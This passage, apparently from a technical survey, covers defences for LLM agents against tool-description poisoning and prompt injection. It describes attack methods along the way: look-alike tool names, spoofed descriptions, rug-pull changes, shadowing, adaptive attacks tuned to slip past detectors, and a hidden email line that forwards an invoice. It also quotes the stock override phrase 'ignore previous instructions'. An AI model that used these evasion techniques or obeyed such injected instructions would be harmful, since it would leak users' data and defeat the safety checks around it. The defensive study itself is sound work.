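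One or two mistaken flags would greatly change the smallest sample's rate, while Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions. Together, the two large surveys suggest that openly poisoned descriptions are rare in public registries.

### Imitated functions and later changes

An attacker who can get a model to choose a malicious function does not need to hide instructions. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) studied malicious functions that imitate genuine ones. An imitation's description reads like ordinary documentation for the same job, but its harmful code runs once the model picks it over the original. Dai and colleagues refined the descriptions automatically until models preferred them. On average, the models chose the imitation 83.23% of the time. GPT-5, which was not used in the refinement, chose it up to 92.13% of the time. Five detectors flagged at most 4.25%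 of the descriptions, and people in a user study could not tell them from harmless ones.

Two servers can also offer functions with the same name. If the office assistant connects to a mail server and a note-taking server that both offer `read_email`, the application needs a way to tell the two functions apart. *Shadowing*, in which a description on one server changes how the model uses a function on another, can happen even when the function names differ. The currency converter's description shadowed `send_email`.

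A function can also change after someone has approved it. Security researchers call a deliberate change of this kind a *rug pull*. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while every identifier stayed the same. Only 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an application that already uses the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Li and Gao found that weak ownership checks at the registries make such takeovers possible.

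Of the servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they were first published. Kraishan's figures cover only what the registry records about a server as a whole. The registry does not record the descriptions of individual functions, so the figures leave out any changes to those.

### From a name to an approved function

Most of the identity checks are simple comparisons that need no language model. The office assistant's application could run them each time it connects to a server:

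1. It converts each function name to a standard form and looks for imitations of names it already knows.
2. It compares the original name, character by character, with a list of permitted functions, and drops any function that is not on the list.
3. It adds a prefix that identifies the server.
4. It computes a hash of the description and parameters and compares it with the one it stored when someone approved the function.
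5. It scans the description and parameters for hidden instructions if the function is new or has changed.
6. It looks up a trust level for the function and for each field that the function returns.

The conversion in step 1 is necessary because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, contains many look-alike characters. A Latin "e" and a Cyrillic "е" are different characters, so two functions with different names can both appear on screen as `read_email`. Unicode normalisation does not turn one alphabet into another, so the application also needs a table of look-alikes. CASCADE, the detector that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built and later audited, replaces look-alike letters and digits that stand in for letters. It then applies its rules to four versions of the text, including the original.

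The application should use the converted name only to detect imitations. If it accepted any name whose converted form was on the permitted list, a `read_email` spelled with a Cyrillic letter would pass. It is safer to require the original name to match exactly, and to raise an alarm if only the converted name matches.

The permitted list has to take effect before the model reads any metadata. In the MCPTox attacks the poisoned function never runs, so refusing to call it would achieve nothing. The list also keeps out imitations like those in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, unless the person who maintains it approves one by mistake. Reading the description is evidently not enough to prevent such mistakes, so approval should depend on who publishes the server. Popularity is not a good substitute, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's number of GitHub stars and the number of security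 weaknesses in its code.

With a prefix, the two functions called `read_email` become `mail.read_email` and `notes.read_email`, so the model can no longer confuse them by name. The application has to assign the prefix from its own record of the connection, since a hostile server could otherwise identify itself as the mail server. A prefix does not stop shadowing, because the model still receives descriptions from both servers. It also does not show who runs the server today. Kraishan therefore recommends that applications also store the host's address and a hash of any package they install, and notify the user when either changes.

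A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. The hash in step 4 should cover the name, the description and the whole parameter definition, because the model reads all three. The application should put the fields in a fixed order first, or a harmless reordering will look like a change. If the hashes differ, the application can withhold the function and show someone the old and new text side by side. Because so many servers change for ordinary reasons, people would soon get used to clicking "approve" if the alarm didn't show them what changed.

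A matching hash shows only that the text is the same as when someone approved it. If the description was already poisoned at that point, the hash will still match. The code behind the description can also change without affecting the hash, so a function could start copying emails to a stranger while its metadata stays the same. The package hash covers this case for software that runs on the user's own computer, but only the operator of a remote server can check what code it is running.

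Dolcetti and colleagues tried a related method, adding a keyed hash to the name of each legitimate function. An attacker cannot produce a valid hash without the secret key. In their test, this caught every successful attempt to call the malicious function before the function ran. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, could not copy the hashes accurately, so the system also rejected its correct calls. An exact comparison in the application's own code avoids that problem because the model has nothing extra to copy. Neither method would have caught the converter attack, in which the model calls only legitimate functions.

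### Scanning descriptions for instructions

The permitted list and the hash both depend on a judgement that the metadata was safe to begin with, and a scanner can help make it. The scanner should read parameter names, parameter descriptions and default values as well as the main description, since an instruction works equally well in any of them. Parameters can also reveal a problem without containing an instruction. For example, a calculator needs numbers, so a required free-text parameter for "conversation context" is suspicious because the model could put private information in it.

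In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on 1,440 descriptions. Several separated malicious from harmless descriptions perfectly and outperformed a set of hand-written rules from Cisco. But all the malicious descriptions came from MCPTox, which used language models to generate them from a few templates, and the harmless ones came from GitHub repositories of developers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A classifier could score perfectly by learning to tell the two sources apart, so the result is weak evidence that these classifiers would detect attacks written in another style.

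Detection is much weaker when the attacker takes the detector into account. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated attacks in which the poisoned function never runs. Their system revised each description according to how well it worked on one model and whether another model recognised it as malicious. On 548 cases from MCPTox, this raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 48.2% to 84.2%, and against o1-mini from 59.5% to 82.9%. It made almost no difference against DeepSeek-R1. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the detection rate fell to 0.3%.

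Existing tools can also miss attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that mcp-scan, a popular open-source scanner, detected only four servers with poisoned descriptions in a test on malicious servers that the researchers had generated in bulk. Mcp-scan also has to launch a server to inspect it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan is complete. An organisation that uses such a scanner should run it on an isolated machine.

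Scanners also produce many false alarms, because descriptions exist to tell the model when and how to use a function, so even harmless ones are full of instructions. A harmless description of `send_email` might tell the model to always confirm the recipient first, or to use this function instead of an older one. The same instructions would be suspicious in an email from a stranger. Dai and colleagues note that detectors easily catch descriptions that order the model to choose a particular function, while their own imitation descriptions contain no such orders and mostly go undetected. Commanding language is therefore a poor sign of an attack in metadata.

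Dolcetti and colleagues used Granite Guardian, a small IBM model trained to recognise unsafe text, to examine each function's description and code. It detected all the poisoned functions, but they describe its false-positive rate on unaltered functions as very high. Another check, which used the same model to judge whether the available functions suited the user's request, had the highest false-positive rate of all. They suspect the false positives occur because the model was trained on ordinary prose, which does not resemble function definitions.

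The rarity of suspicious descriptions makes this worse. If 18 of 67,057 servers have them, as Li and Gao found, a scanner that caught all 18 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about 670 false alarms. But a false alarm does less harm here than it does for a tool result, because the scan runs once for each new or changed function, before any user is waiting, so a person can look at each flag. An organisation that approves 50 functions with a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of them has to review about five.

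Another option is to discard the original description. Dolcetti and colleagues had a model write a new one based only on the function's code. This reduced the success rate of both tool poisoning attacks to zero, and for most of the models, accuracy changed little or improved. The method requires access to the code, and the test did not include attacks designed to fool the rewriting model. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes a defence called Tool-Guard, which counters poisoned descriptions by isolating the agent's planning. In tests with models such as GPT-4o, it reduced attack success to negligible levels on the AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench benchmarks.

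### Trust levels for functions and fields

An approved function with an accurate description can still return a prompt injection, and some functions are much more likely to do so than others. `read_email` is riskier than a calculator because it returns text written by outsiders, while a calculator returns a number computed from the user's own figures. Running the same detectors on both wastes time on the calculator and adds false alarms.

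One function can also return fields that deserve different treatment. For the office assistant with a calculator added, the levels might look like this:

| Function | Returned field | Who can influence it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Subject, body and sender's display name | Anyone who can email the user | Full screening |
| `read_email` | Date received | The user's mail system | Check that it is a date |
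| `search_web` | Page titles and extracts | Anyone who can publish a page | Full screening |
| `send_email` | Delivery status | The user's mail system | Check that it is a known code |
| Calculator | Answer | No outsider | Check that it is a number |

The format checks make the lighter treatment safe. If the calculator returns a paragraph, the paragraph fails the check and goes to full screening, whatever the calculator's trust level. The pipeline should also attach the trust level to the approved function, including its server and hash, not just its name. Otherwise an attacker could avoid screening by giving a hostile function the calculator's name.

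Someone has to assign the levels, and an agent may have hundreds of functions. In the Perplexity pipeline, developers flag the risky functions by hand. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, built MCPSEC, a system that makes a similar judgement from the metadata alone. This is useful because 3,007 of the 18,770 registry servers they counted, or 16%, offered neither a package nor source code to inspect. MCPSEC uses a language model to infer where a function's data probably comes from, and then rates each possible route into the model's input on four points:

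- whether the function passes the outside text on word for word or only summarises it
- whether anyone can write that text, or only people with an account or local access
- whether the output is free text, or something restricted such as a number or an identifier
- whether the server removes instructions before returning the text

The evaluation covered 177 functions from 20 widely used servers, and MCPSEC flagged 143 of the functions. Controlled tests confirmed that 95 were vulnerable, meaning that an outsider's text could reach the model in a form that can carry instructions. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those, a recall of 98.9%, but high recall is easier to achieve when a method flags about four in five functions. A simpler method, in which the same language model answered once and then reviewed its own answer, flagged 98 functions and found 81 of the 95. MCPSEC therefore found 13 more vulnerable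 functions but raised 45 more flags. Some of its unconfirmed flags may also be correct, since the team could not test every function safely.

This is a reasonable trade for assigning trust levels, because an unnecessary flag means some extra screening, while a missed function lets outsiders' text into the model unchecked. The analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server. It showed that 132 of the functions examined passed on outside data without sanitising it, so an application cannot rely on servers to do the screening.

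MCPSEC assumes that the server is honest. A malicious server could describe its function as returning only a number and receive a low-risk rating, which is another reason to check identities first and enforce the declared format in code.

### Removing functions that the task does not need

Once the user's request arrives, the application can narrow the list of functions further with a *tool filter*. A language model reads the request and the available functions and picks the ones the task needs, and the application removes the others. For "summarise this week's supplier emails", the filter would keep `read_email` and remove `send_email`. The hidden line in the sixth email can still influence the agent's model, but the model no longer has a function for forwarding the invoice. The email also can't affect which functions are kept, because the filter runs before the agent reads any tool results.

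In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this simple filter cut the attack success rate from 57.69% to 6.84%. Benign utility fell from 83.02% to 73.13%, while utility under attack rose from 50.01% to 56.28%. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) gives results for each of AgentDojo's four settings. The task counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Setting | Tasks completed without an attack: no filter | With filter | Attack success rate: no filter | With filter |
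|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 14 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 49.3% | 15.3% |
| Slack | 20 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| Travel | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 27.1% | 10.7% |
| Workspace | 31 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 26.7% | 2.9% |

Here the agent failed 12 of the 80 tasks that it could complete without the filter. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a similar attack success rate with the filter, 6.5%, but no loss of benign utility, which was 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without. However, AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, and the 95% interval around the 69.7% runs from 59.2% to 80.3%, so the result is compatible with a loss of several points. In the two tests that started from a higher benign utility, about 83%, the filter reduced it by 10 to 12 points.

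Some of the lost tasks probably fail because the filter removes a function that the agent needs. *Les Dissonances* describes a case where the user asked for stock prices and the filter removed the search engine, perhaps because the model classified it as unnecessary. The filter also has to select functions before the task's requirements are clear. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier needs, the right functions depend on an email that the agent has not opened yet.

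Tool results cannot affect which functions the filter keeps, but the functions' descriptions can, because the filter reads them. *Les Dissonances* (2025) shows that a malicious description can be worded so that the filter keeps the function, and that such wording brought the attack success rate back to about what it was without the filter. The permitted list and the hash check should therefore run first, so that the filter chooses only among functions with approved descriptions.

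A more accurate filter would not help when the user's task needs the same function as the attack. This is a likely reason why banking had the highest remaining attack success rate in the table. An agent that pays a bill must have a function for sending money, and an attacker who wants a payment needs no other function. The office assistant has the same problem if the user asks it to answer the suppliers' questions. The filter correctly keeps both `read_email` and `send_email`, so the line in the sixth email can work as it did without a filter. A reply to the supplier and a forwarded invoice both use `send_email` and differ only in the recipient and the text, which the model fills in after reading the emails.

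## Rules and trained classifiers that read the result

A tool filter cannot distinguish the user's reply from the forwarded invoice when both need `send_email`, so the pipeline also has to examine the text of the emails. Fixed rules and small trained models do this with the least compute. They take about a millisecond to a tenth of a second per text, fast enough to check every result.

### Preparing the email

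`read_email` returns a structure with named fields: an identifier, a date, the sender's address and display name, a subject, a body and perhaps a list of attachments. The screen first extracts the fields that can hold free text. It skips identifiers and timestamps because scanning them takes time and can cause false alarms.

Text that the extraction leaves out goes unchecked. Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender*, the documentation of an add-on for building agents, lists such gaps. By default, the add-on matches patterns only in common text fields, such as an email's subject and body, and a developer has to switch on a classifier to cover the others. Neither check covers field names or the contents of images, recordings and linked documents. If the supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF, the add-on scans the covering email but not the invoice. The add-on also never receives the results of functions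 that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as a hosted web search.

Next, the screen recovers text that an HTML email hides from human readers, as most of the web pages in Sewani's report did. It has to scan the text as the model will receive it, which may differ from what a person would see. If `read_email` strips out the formatting, for example, white text on a white background becomes ordinary text. The screen could also treat hidden text as a warning sign, but only as one among several, because newsletters routinely hide a line of preview text for the inbox list.

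Encoded text needs a similar step. Base64 writes data using 64 plain characters, so "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". A rule that looks for English words won't match this, but a capable model may be able to read it. The screen therefore decodes any string that looks like Base64 or a web-address encoding and scans the decoded copy too, though this works only for encodings the developer thought of.

The screen also replaces look-alike characters, as the application did with function names. Body text needs more care, because replacing the Cyrillic letters in a Russian supplier's email with Latin look-alikes produces nonsense. The safe approach is to normalise a copy for the rules and leave the original unchanged.

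### Matching patterns

Most rules are *regular expressions*, which are patterns that match text with variable parts. One rule can match "ignore previous instructions" with any capitalization and spacing. Rules always give the same result for the same text, and a developer can add one as soon as a new attack appears. They work well against copied attacks, such as the widely shared templates that Khodayari and colleagues found on public pages.

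Rules flag some harmless text and miss some attacks. A rule that matches "ignore previous instructions" flags a security newsletter that quotes the phrase. It misses the line in the sixth email, which politely asks for the latest invoice to be forwarded and contains no suspicious phrase. A rule broad enough to match that line would also match the bookkeeper's request.

### Windows, scores and thresholds

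A trained classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, but small classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once. Prompt Guard 2 is a widely used open detector. Its model card, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, gives a limit of 512 tokens and recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. A 7,000-token result, about the longest in AgentDojo, needs 14 segments. It needs 16 if each segment overlaps the last by 64 tokens, which makes a boundary less likely to cut an injection in half.

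The screen then compares the highest window score with a threshold t:

flag the result if max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ t

Averaging the window scores instead would hide a short attack. If one window out of 14 scores 0.97 and the others score 0.02, the average is only 0.09. Shorter windows make a single hostile sentence stand out more, but they also remove the context that shows whom it addresses. No window size helps when the instruction is split between two distant passages that each look harmless.

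A developer can set the threshold by scoring 1,000 harmless results from the agent's own traffic and choosing the value that only 10 exceed. This fixes the false-positive rate at about 1% and requires no examples of attacks. It is better than the 0.5 threshold many screens use, which isn't based on the particular mailbox's traffic.

Detectors with similar overall scores can catch very different shares of attacks when few false alarms are allowed. Researchers often report the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On Meta's private test of direct jailbreaks in English, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 and its successor 0.998. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the first caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second 97.5%.

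### How detectors learn

The simplest learned detector compares new text with known attacks. An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The detector measures the similarity of two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The detector flags the text if the closest stored attack is similar enough. A developer can add a new attack by storing one more vector, and the detector can catch a paraphrase that no rule would match. But similarity of meaning is the wrong test for the office assistant, because the attacker's request and the bookkeeper's mean nearly the same thing.

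Another method is to take a small language model and train it further on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The training adjusts the model to reduce its *cross-entropy loss*:

L = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of examples, yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text, and pᵢ is the model's probability that example i is an attack. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. An attack that the model scores at 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, and one that it scores at 0.1 adds 2.303, so confident mistakes raise the loss far more than hesitant correct answers. The model can lower the loss by using any difference between the two groups of texts, even one unrelated to injection.

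For Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a penalty that discourages the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely, and credits it with the large gain over the first version. Meta also narrowed what the detector looks for by dropping the first version's separate "injection" label, whose objective it found "too broad to be useful". Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue page for the first version, had recommended using that label on third-party content, where prompt-like text is not expected. Prompt Guard 2 flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The line in the sixth email asks for an invoice and doesn't try to override earlier instructions, so "benign" is correct by this definition.

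This narrow definition suits the standard AgentDojo attack, a message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task first. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo at a 3% loss in utility, compared with 22.2% for a detector from ProtectAI and 13.5% for one from Deepset. A smaller version prevented 78.4% and took 19 milliseconds per window, compared with 92 for the larger one.

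A third type of detector, including the one Dong and colleagues built, works on a language model's *activations*, or hidden states, which are the values the model computes as it reads. A *linear probe* multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results, z = w · h + b, where h is the list of values from one layer of the model. The probe converts z to a probability and is trained with the same cross-entropy loss. Dong and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 in tests on eight models, with applications, attacks and agent instructions that the probes had not been trained on.

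A probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally give. Dong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the small open model Qwen3-8B read the records of other agents' work. A probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as each agent's own probe, but running a second model takes more computation than reusing what the agent has already computed.

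### The MCP-Guard pipeline

Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, combined rules, a fine-tuned classifier and a language model, and measured each combination. The first stage has seven detectors for patterns such as database commands, shell commands, paths to sensitive files and phrases typical of injection. A match blocks the item at once, and everything else goes to a classifier built on the E5 embedding model. Training all of E5's weights on the benchmark's own examples raised the classifier's accuracy from 65.37% to 96.01%.

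A general-purpose language model then arbitrates. Given a fixed prompt, it judges a tool description in one word: safe, unsafe or unsure. "Safe" and "unsafe" are final. If the answer is "unsure", the pipeline uses the classifier's score and blocks the item if the score exceeds 0.45.

The test set contained 432 attacks and 621 harmless tool descriptions. These totals and the counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

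| Configuration | Attacks caught | Recall | Harmless items flagged | Precision | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 168 | 38.89% | 4 | 97.67% | 1.8 ms |
| Classifier | 404 | 93.52% | 14 | 96.65% | 55 ms |
| Rules and classifier | 406 | 93.98% | 17 | 95.98% | 49 ms |
| All stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 99.54% | 40 | 91.49% | 506 ms |
| All stages, average over eight language models | 425 | 98.47% | 103 | 81.80% | 456 ms |

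The rules' recall was low partly by design. A stage-one match blocks an item without further checks, so Xing and colleagues tightened the keywords until few harmless items matched and left the missed attacks to the later stages. Six of the seven rule detectors averaged 98.63% recall in separate tests, but each was tested only on the kind of attack it was written for. The seventh, for prompt injection, has no separate result. Adding the rules to the classifier produced only two more detections and three more false alarms. Their main benefit was saving about six milliseconds per item.

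False positives rose from 17 after the first two stages to between 36 and 259 after the full pipeline, depending on which of the eight language models was used. Xing and colleagues had presented the arbitrator as a way to keep false positives down. On average, the full pipeline flagged 16.5% of harmless descriptions, compared with 2.7% for the first two stages. Attacks made up 41% of the items in this test. If they made up only 0.1% and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in a hundred of the full pipeline's flags would be correct.

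The arbitration rule does not fully explain these results either. TinyLlama, one of the eight models, caught 13.66% of attacks on its own, yet the pipeline that used it caught 97.22%. If its "safe" verdicts had overruled the classifier, recall would have been much lower. The figures better fit an arbitrator that could add flags but seldom removed them, as under the cautious rule for combining detectors.

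All the test items were tool definitions. The attacks, many of them written by GPT-4 or adapted from lists of malicious commands, were in the fields of these definitions, and the harmless items were ordinary tool descriptions. The results therefore apply to scanning metadata and give little indication of how MCP-Guard would handle one hostile sentence in a long email thread. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2026) repeat the 96.01% accuracy figure but no longer claim that the arbitrator minimises false positives.

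### Results on unfamiliar text

MCP-Guard's classifier was trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the other 20%, so the test attacks came from the same sources as the training attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this practice inflates a detector's scores. He collected 18 datasets totaling 105,000 texts and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. The usual test drew both training and test texts from every dataset, while a stricter test held out each dataset in turn and tested the probes on it.

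For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 points across the four models. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless texts, so a probe could classify those texts correctly just by recognising their dataset. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, but none closed the gap. On LLMail, a collection of injection attempts by email, a probe on unfamiliar data was right 71% or 29% of the time, depending on which token's activations it used.

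Mozilla.ai tested ten ready-made detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. The attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark that embeds injections in realistic documents, and included 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables. The harmless items were 11,248 prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix. The table shows five of the detectors. Its last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

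| Detector | Recall on emails | Recall on tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |

Sentinel looks like the best choice for emails but is useless for tables, so a test on one format is a poor guide to another. Mozilla.ai concludes that PIGuard is a strong detector that also lets harmless prompts through. The claim about detection is fair, but a screen that stopped a quarter of harmless results would make the office assistant unusable. The test doesn't show whether PIGuard would do this, because the harmless items were prompts rather than emails or tables. It also can't show how often any of these detectors flags an ordinary supplier's email.

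Mozilla.ai also tested two small judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on 13,054 function calls, some correct and some with faults such as missing parameters. Without worked examples in the instructions, FlowJudge had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.09 and GLIDER 0.38. Three worked examples raised FlowJudge's score to 0.50, but its repeated runs on the same data agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.27, where 1 is full agreement. For one correct call, FlowJudge's output in the first run stated that all the parameters were present but marked the call down for missing details. The test covered accidental faults rather than attacks, and neither model was built to judge function calls.

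### False alarms from trigger words

Detectors trained on attacks tend to associate certain words with attacks, so a harmless email containing "ignore" or "system" may get a high attack score. NotInject is a test set of harmless texts that deliberately contain such words. According to *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 3.16% of them. The same page reports very different results on two attack datasets. Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.3% of the attacks in Gandalf, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password, but had an F1 score of only 0.235 on a dataset from Deepset. An F1 that low means that either precision or recall was below 24%. It was probably recall, because Prompt Guard 2 detects only explicit attempts to override instructions.

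Probes have the same problem in a less obvious form. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, re-examined the method of Dong and colleagues. In the standard AgentDojo data, the harmless examples are other moments in attacked runs, before or after the injection arrives. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool result longer. A simple formula using only seven numbers, which described position in the conversation and text lengths, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the words or the model.

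They therefore built fairer comparisons. For each attack they took its *clean twin*, the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes by replacing the attacker's request with a harmless notice inside the same attention-grabbing block, and inserted harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Then they trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its harmless examples. The table shows the median share of each type that the probes flagged across six models, at the default threshold of 0.5.

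| Type of text | Familiar applications: standard probe | New probe | Unfamiliar applications: standard probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe usually scored an attack above its clean twin (AUROC 0.87 in familiar applications), so it had learned something about injections. But at the default threshold it would flag nearly everything the office assistant reads at certain points in a task. The new data removed most of these false alarms. The same classifier trained on the old data still flagged 59% of clean twins in familiar applications, so the improvement came mainly from the new examples. Adding clean twins mostly stopped the classifier relying on position, and adding look-alikes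 stopped it relying on formatting.

The row for harmless instructions is the most relevant to the bookkeeper's email. None of the probes was trained on such instructions, and even the new one flagged a third of them in familiar applications. In unfamiliar applications it flagged fewer, but it also missed 42% of the plain-text attacks, which are the ones most like the line in the sixth email. A better threshold partly makes up for this. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results from the training applications, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent in familiar applications and 82% in unfamiliar ones. The standard probe caught 79% and 80%, respectively.

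Nobody in this exchange tested an attacker who targets the probe. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly, but they selected rewrites for fooling the agent rather than for lowering the probe's score. Their probes still reached AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.999. They also appended a sentence telling the model not to represent its awareness of the injection, which had little effect. Kale and Vishwanath cite earlier work in which attackers optimised their text until a model's hidden states looked harmless.

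### StackOne Defender as a packaged screen

A developer can buy or download most of these steps as a package. StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, documents one such package in *Defender*. The software extracts the free-text fields, matches patterns, and runs a small classifier on the same content. According to its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, it also replaces look-alike characters, decodes Base64 and web-address encodings, removes labels that imitate the system or the assistant, and scores the text sentence by sentence. In StackOne's description of the two tiers, pattern matching and the classifier, one sentence over the threshold is enough to block a result.

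The default thresholds are 0.5 for medium risk and 0.8 for high risk. Only high-risk results can lead to a block, and blocking is off until the developer turns it on, so a new installation records suspicious results and passes them to the agent. By default, StackOne skips the scan for anything over 1 megabyte or 10,000 words. An agent that handles long documents needs one of the other documented settings, which scan or block them.

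The performance figures come from StackOne itself. It advertises an F1 score of 90.8% and about 10 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor. StackOne's *The Leading Prompt Injection Defense* gives about 2.5 milliseconds for the classifier, and in its main documentation the company promises less than 100 milliseconds for typical responses. The false-positive rate on real business data is more useful to a buyer. Dingeto's *Detection Isn't the Hard Part* says StackOne cut that rate from roughly 7% to about 0.2% with two changes outside the model. He notes that at 7%, an agent would lose a legitimate employee record about once in every 14 calls.

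The newer StackOne documentation also describes a hybrid mode. Rules and the classifier still check every result, and a language model reviews the ones they flag as suspicious.

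## Referring uncertain cases to a language model or a person

A pipeline that refers only its suspicious results to a language model, as StackOne's hybrid mode does, needs two thresholds instead of one. Results that score between them get the verdict *review*. If s is the score from the cheaper stages, t_r the review threshold and t_b the block threshold, the rule is:

- allow if s < t_r
- review if t_r ≤ s < t_b
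- block if s ≥ t_b

### Choosing the two thresholds

Published thresholds tend to be round numbers. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) set theirs at 0.35 and 0.65 in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested Jev, a commercial safety judge whose vendor recommends 0.35 and 0.70.

The costs of each mistake give a better basis for the choice. Suppose that the score is a true probability of an attack and that the reviewer is always right. Let M be the cost of letting an attack through, B the cost of blocking a harmless text and R the cost of a review. Allowing a text costs s × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − s) × B. Review is cheaper than both when:

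R / M < s < 1 − R / B

If a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a review, and a wrong block costs five times as much as a review, the system should refer cases with an attack probability between 0.01 and 0.80. A referral band centred on 0.5 makes sense only if the two mistakes cost the same.

In practice reviewers make mistakes, and a classifier's score can be far from a true probability, especially for unfamiliar attacks. Majhi and colleagues trained a cheap classifier on jailbreak prompts from four sources and tested it on five others. Of the 3,196 attacks in the test, 2,307 (72.2%) scored so low that the pipeline would allow them without a review. Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side of the midpoint raised the pipeline's F1 score from 0.478 to 0.573. Sending every prompt to the stronger model gave 0.981. (Attacks made up 97% of this test, so even a detector that flagged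 everything would score 0.985.)

These were prompts typed by users, not tool results, but any pipeline that escalates by score has the same weakness. Perplexity tags its borderline cases and uses them for retraining, according to The Decoder, but that does not reveal mistakes made with high confidence. A pipeline could find some of those by sending a small random sample of low-scoring results for review.

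### What the reviewing model reads

Suppose the sixth email falls in the review band. The pipeline gives a language model the email's text and a description of what counts as an attack. It can also provide the user's request and the name of the function that returned the text, two inputs that most small classifiers never receive.

*MAS-Guard* (2026), a set of guardrails for agents, includes instructions for checking whether the returned content works as a live instruction to the assistant or its tools. Examples include attempts to override the developer's instructions, requests for confidential information and attempts to start a task that the user did not authorise. Sensitive data alone does not make the text a live instruction. The bookkeeper's request would not count as one, because it is addressed to a person.

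The reviewing model answers "allow" or "block" with a short reason, and allows uncertain cases. This default keeps false alarms down. But when a reviewer receives only doubtful results, the default also lets through attacks that neither stage could classify confidently.

A second, stronger model can settle some of these cases. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) inserted instructions into commercial contracts, which are full of legitimate commands. Four of the eleven small detectors they tried flagged more than 40% of the unaltered contracts. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge each instruction by its target and effect, and sent whatever it flagged to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

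Haiku alone flagged 80% of the contracts that contained a harmless note addressed to AI systems. The second check reduced this to zero and kept Haiku's 90% recall, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. Keeping only the flags to which Haiku assigned at least 95% confidence lowered recall to 84.4% and still left 65% of the contracts with harmless notes flagged. The attacks came from nine templates, and nobody revised them to fool the reviewing models.

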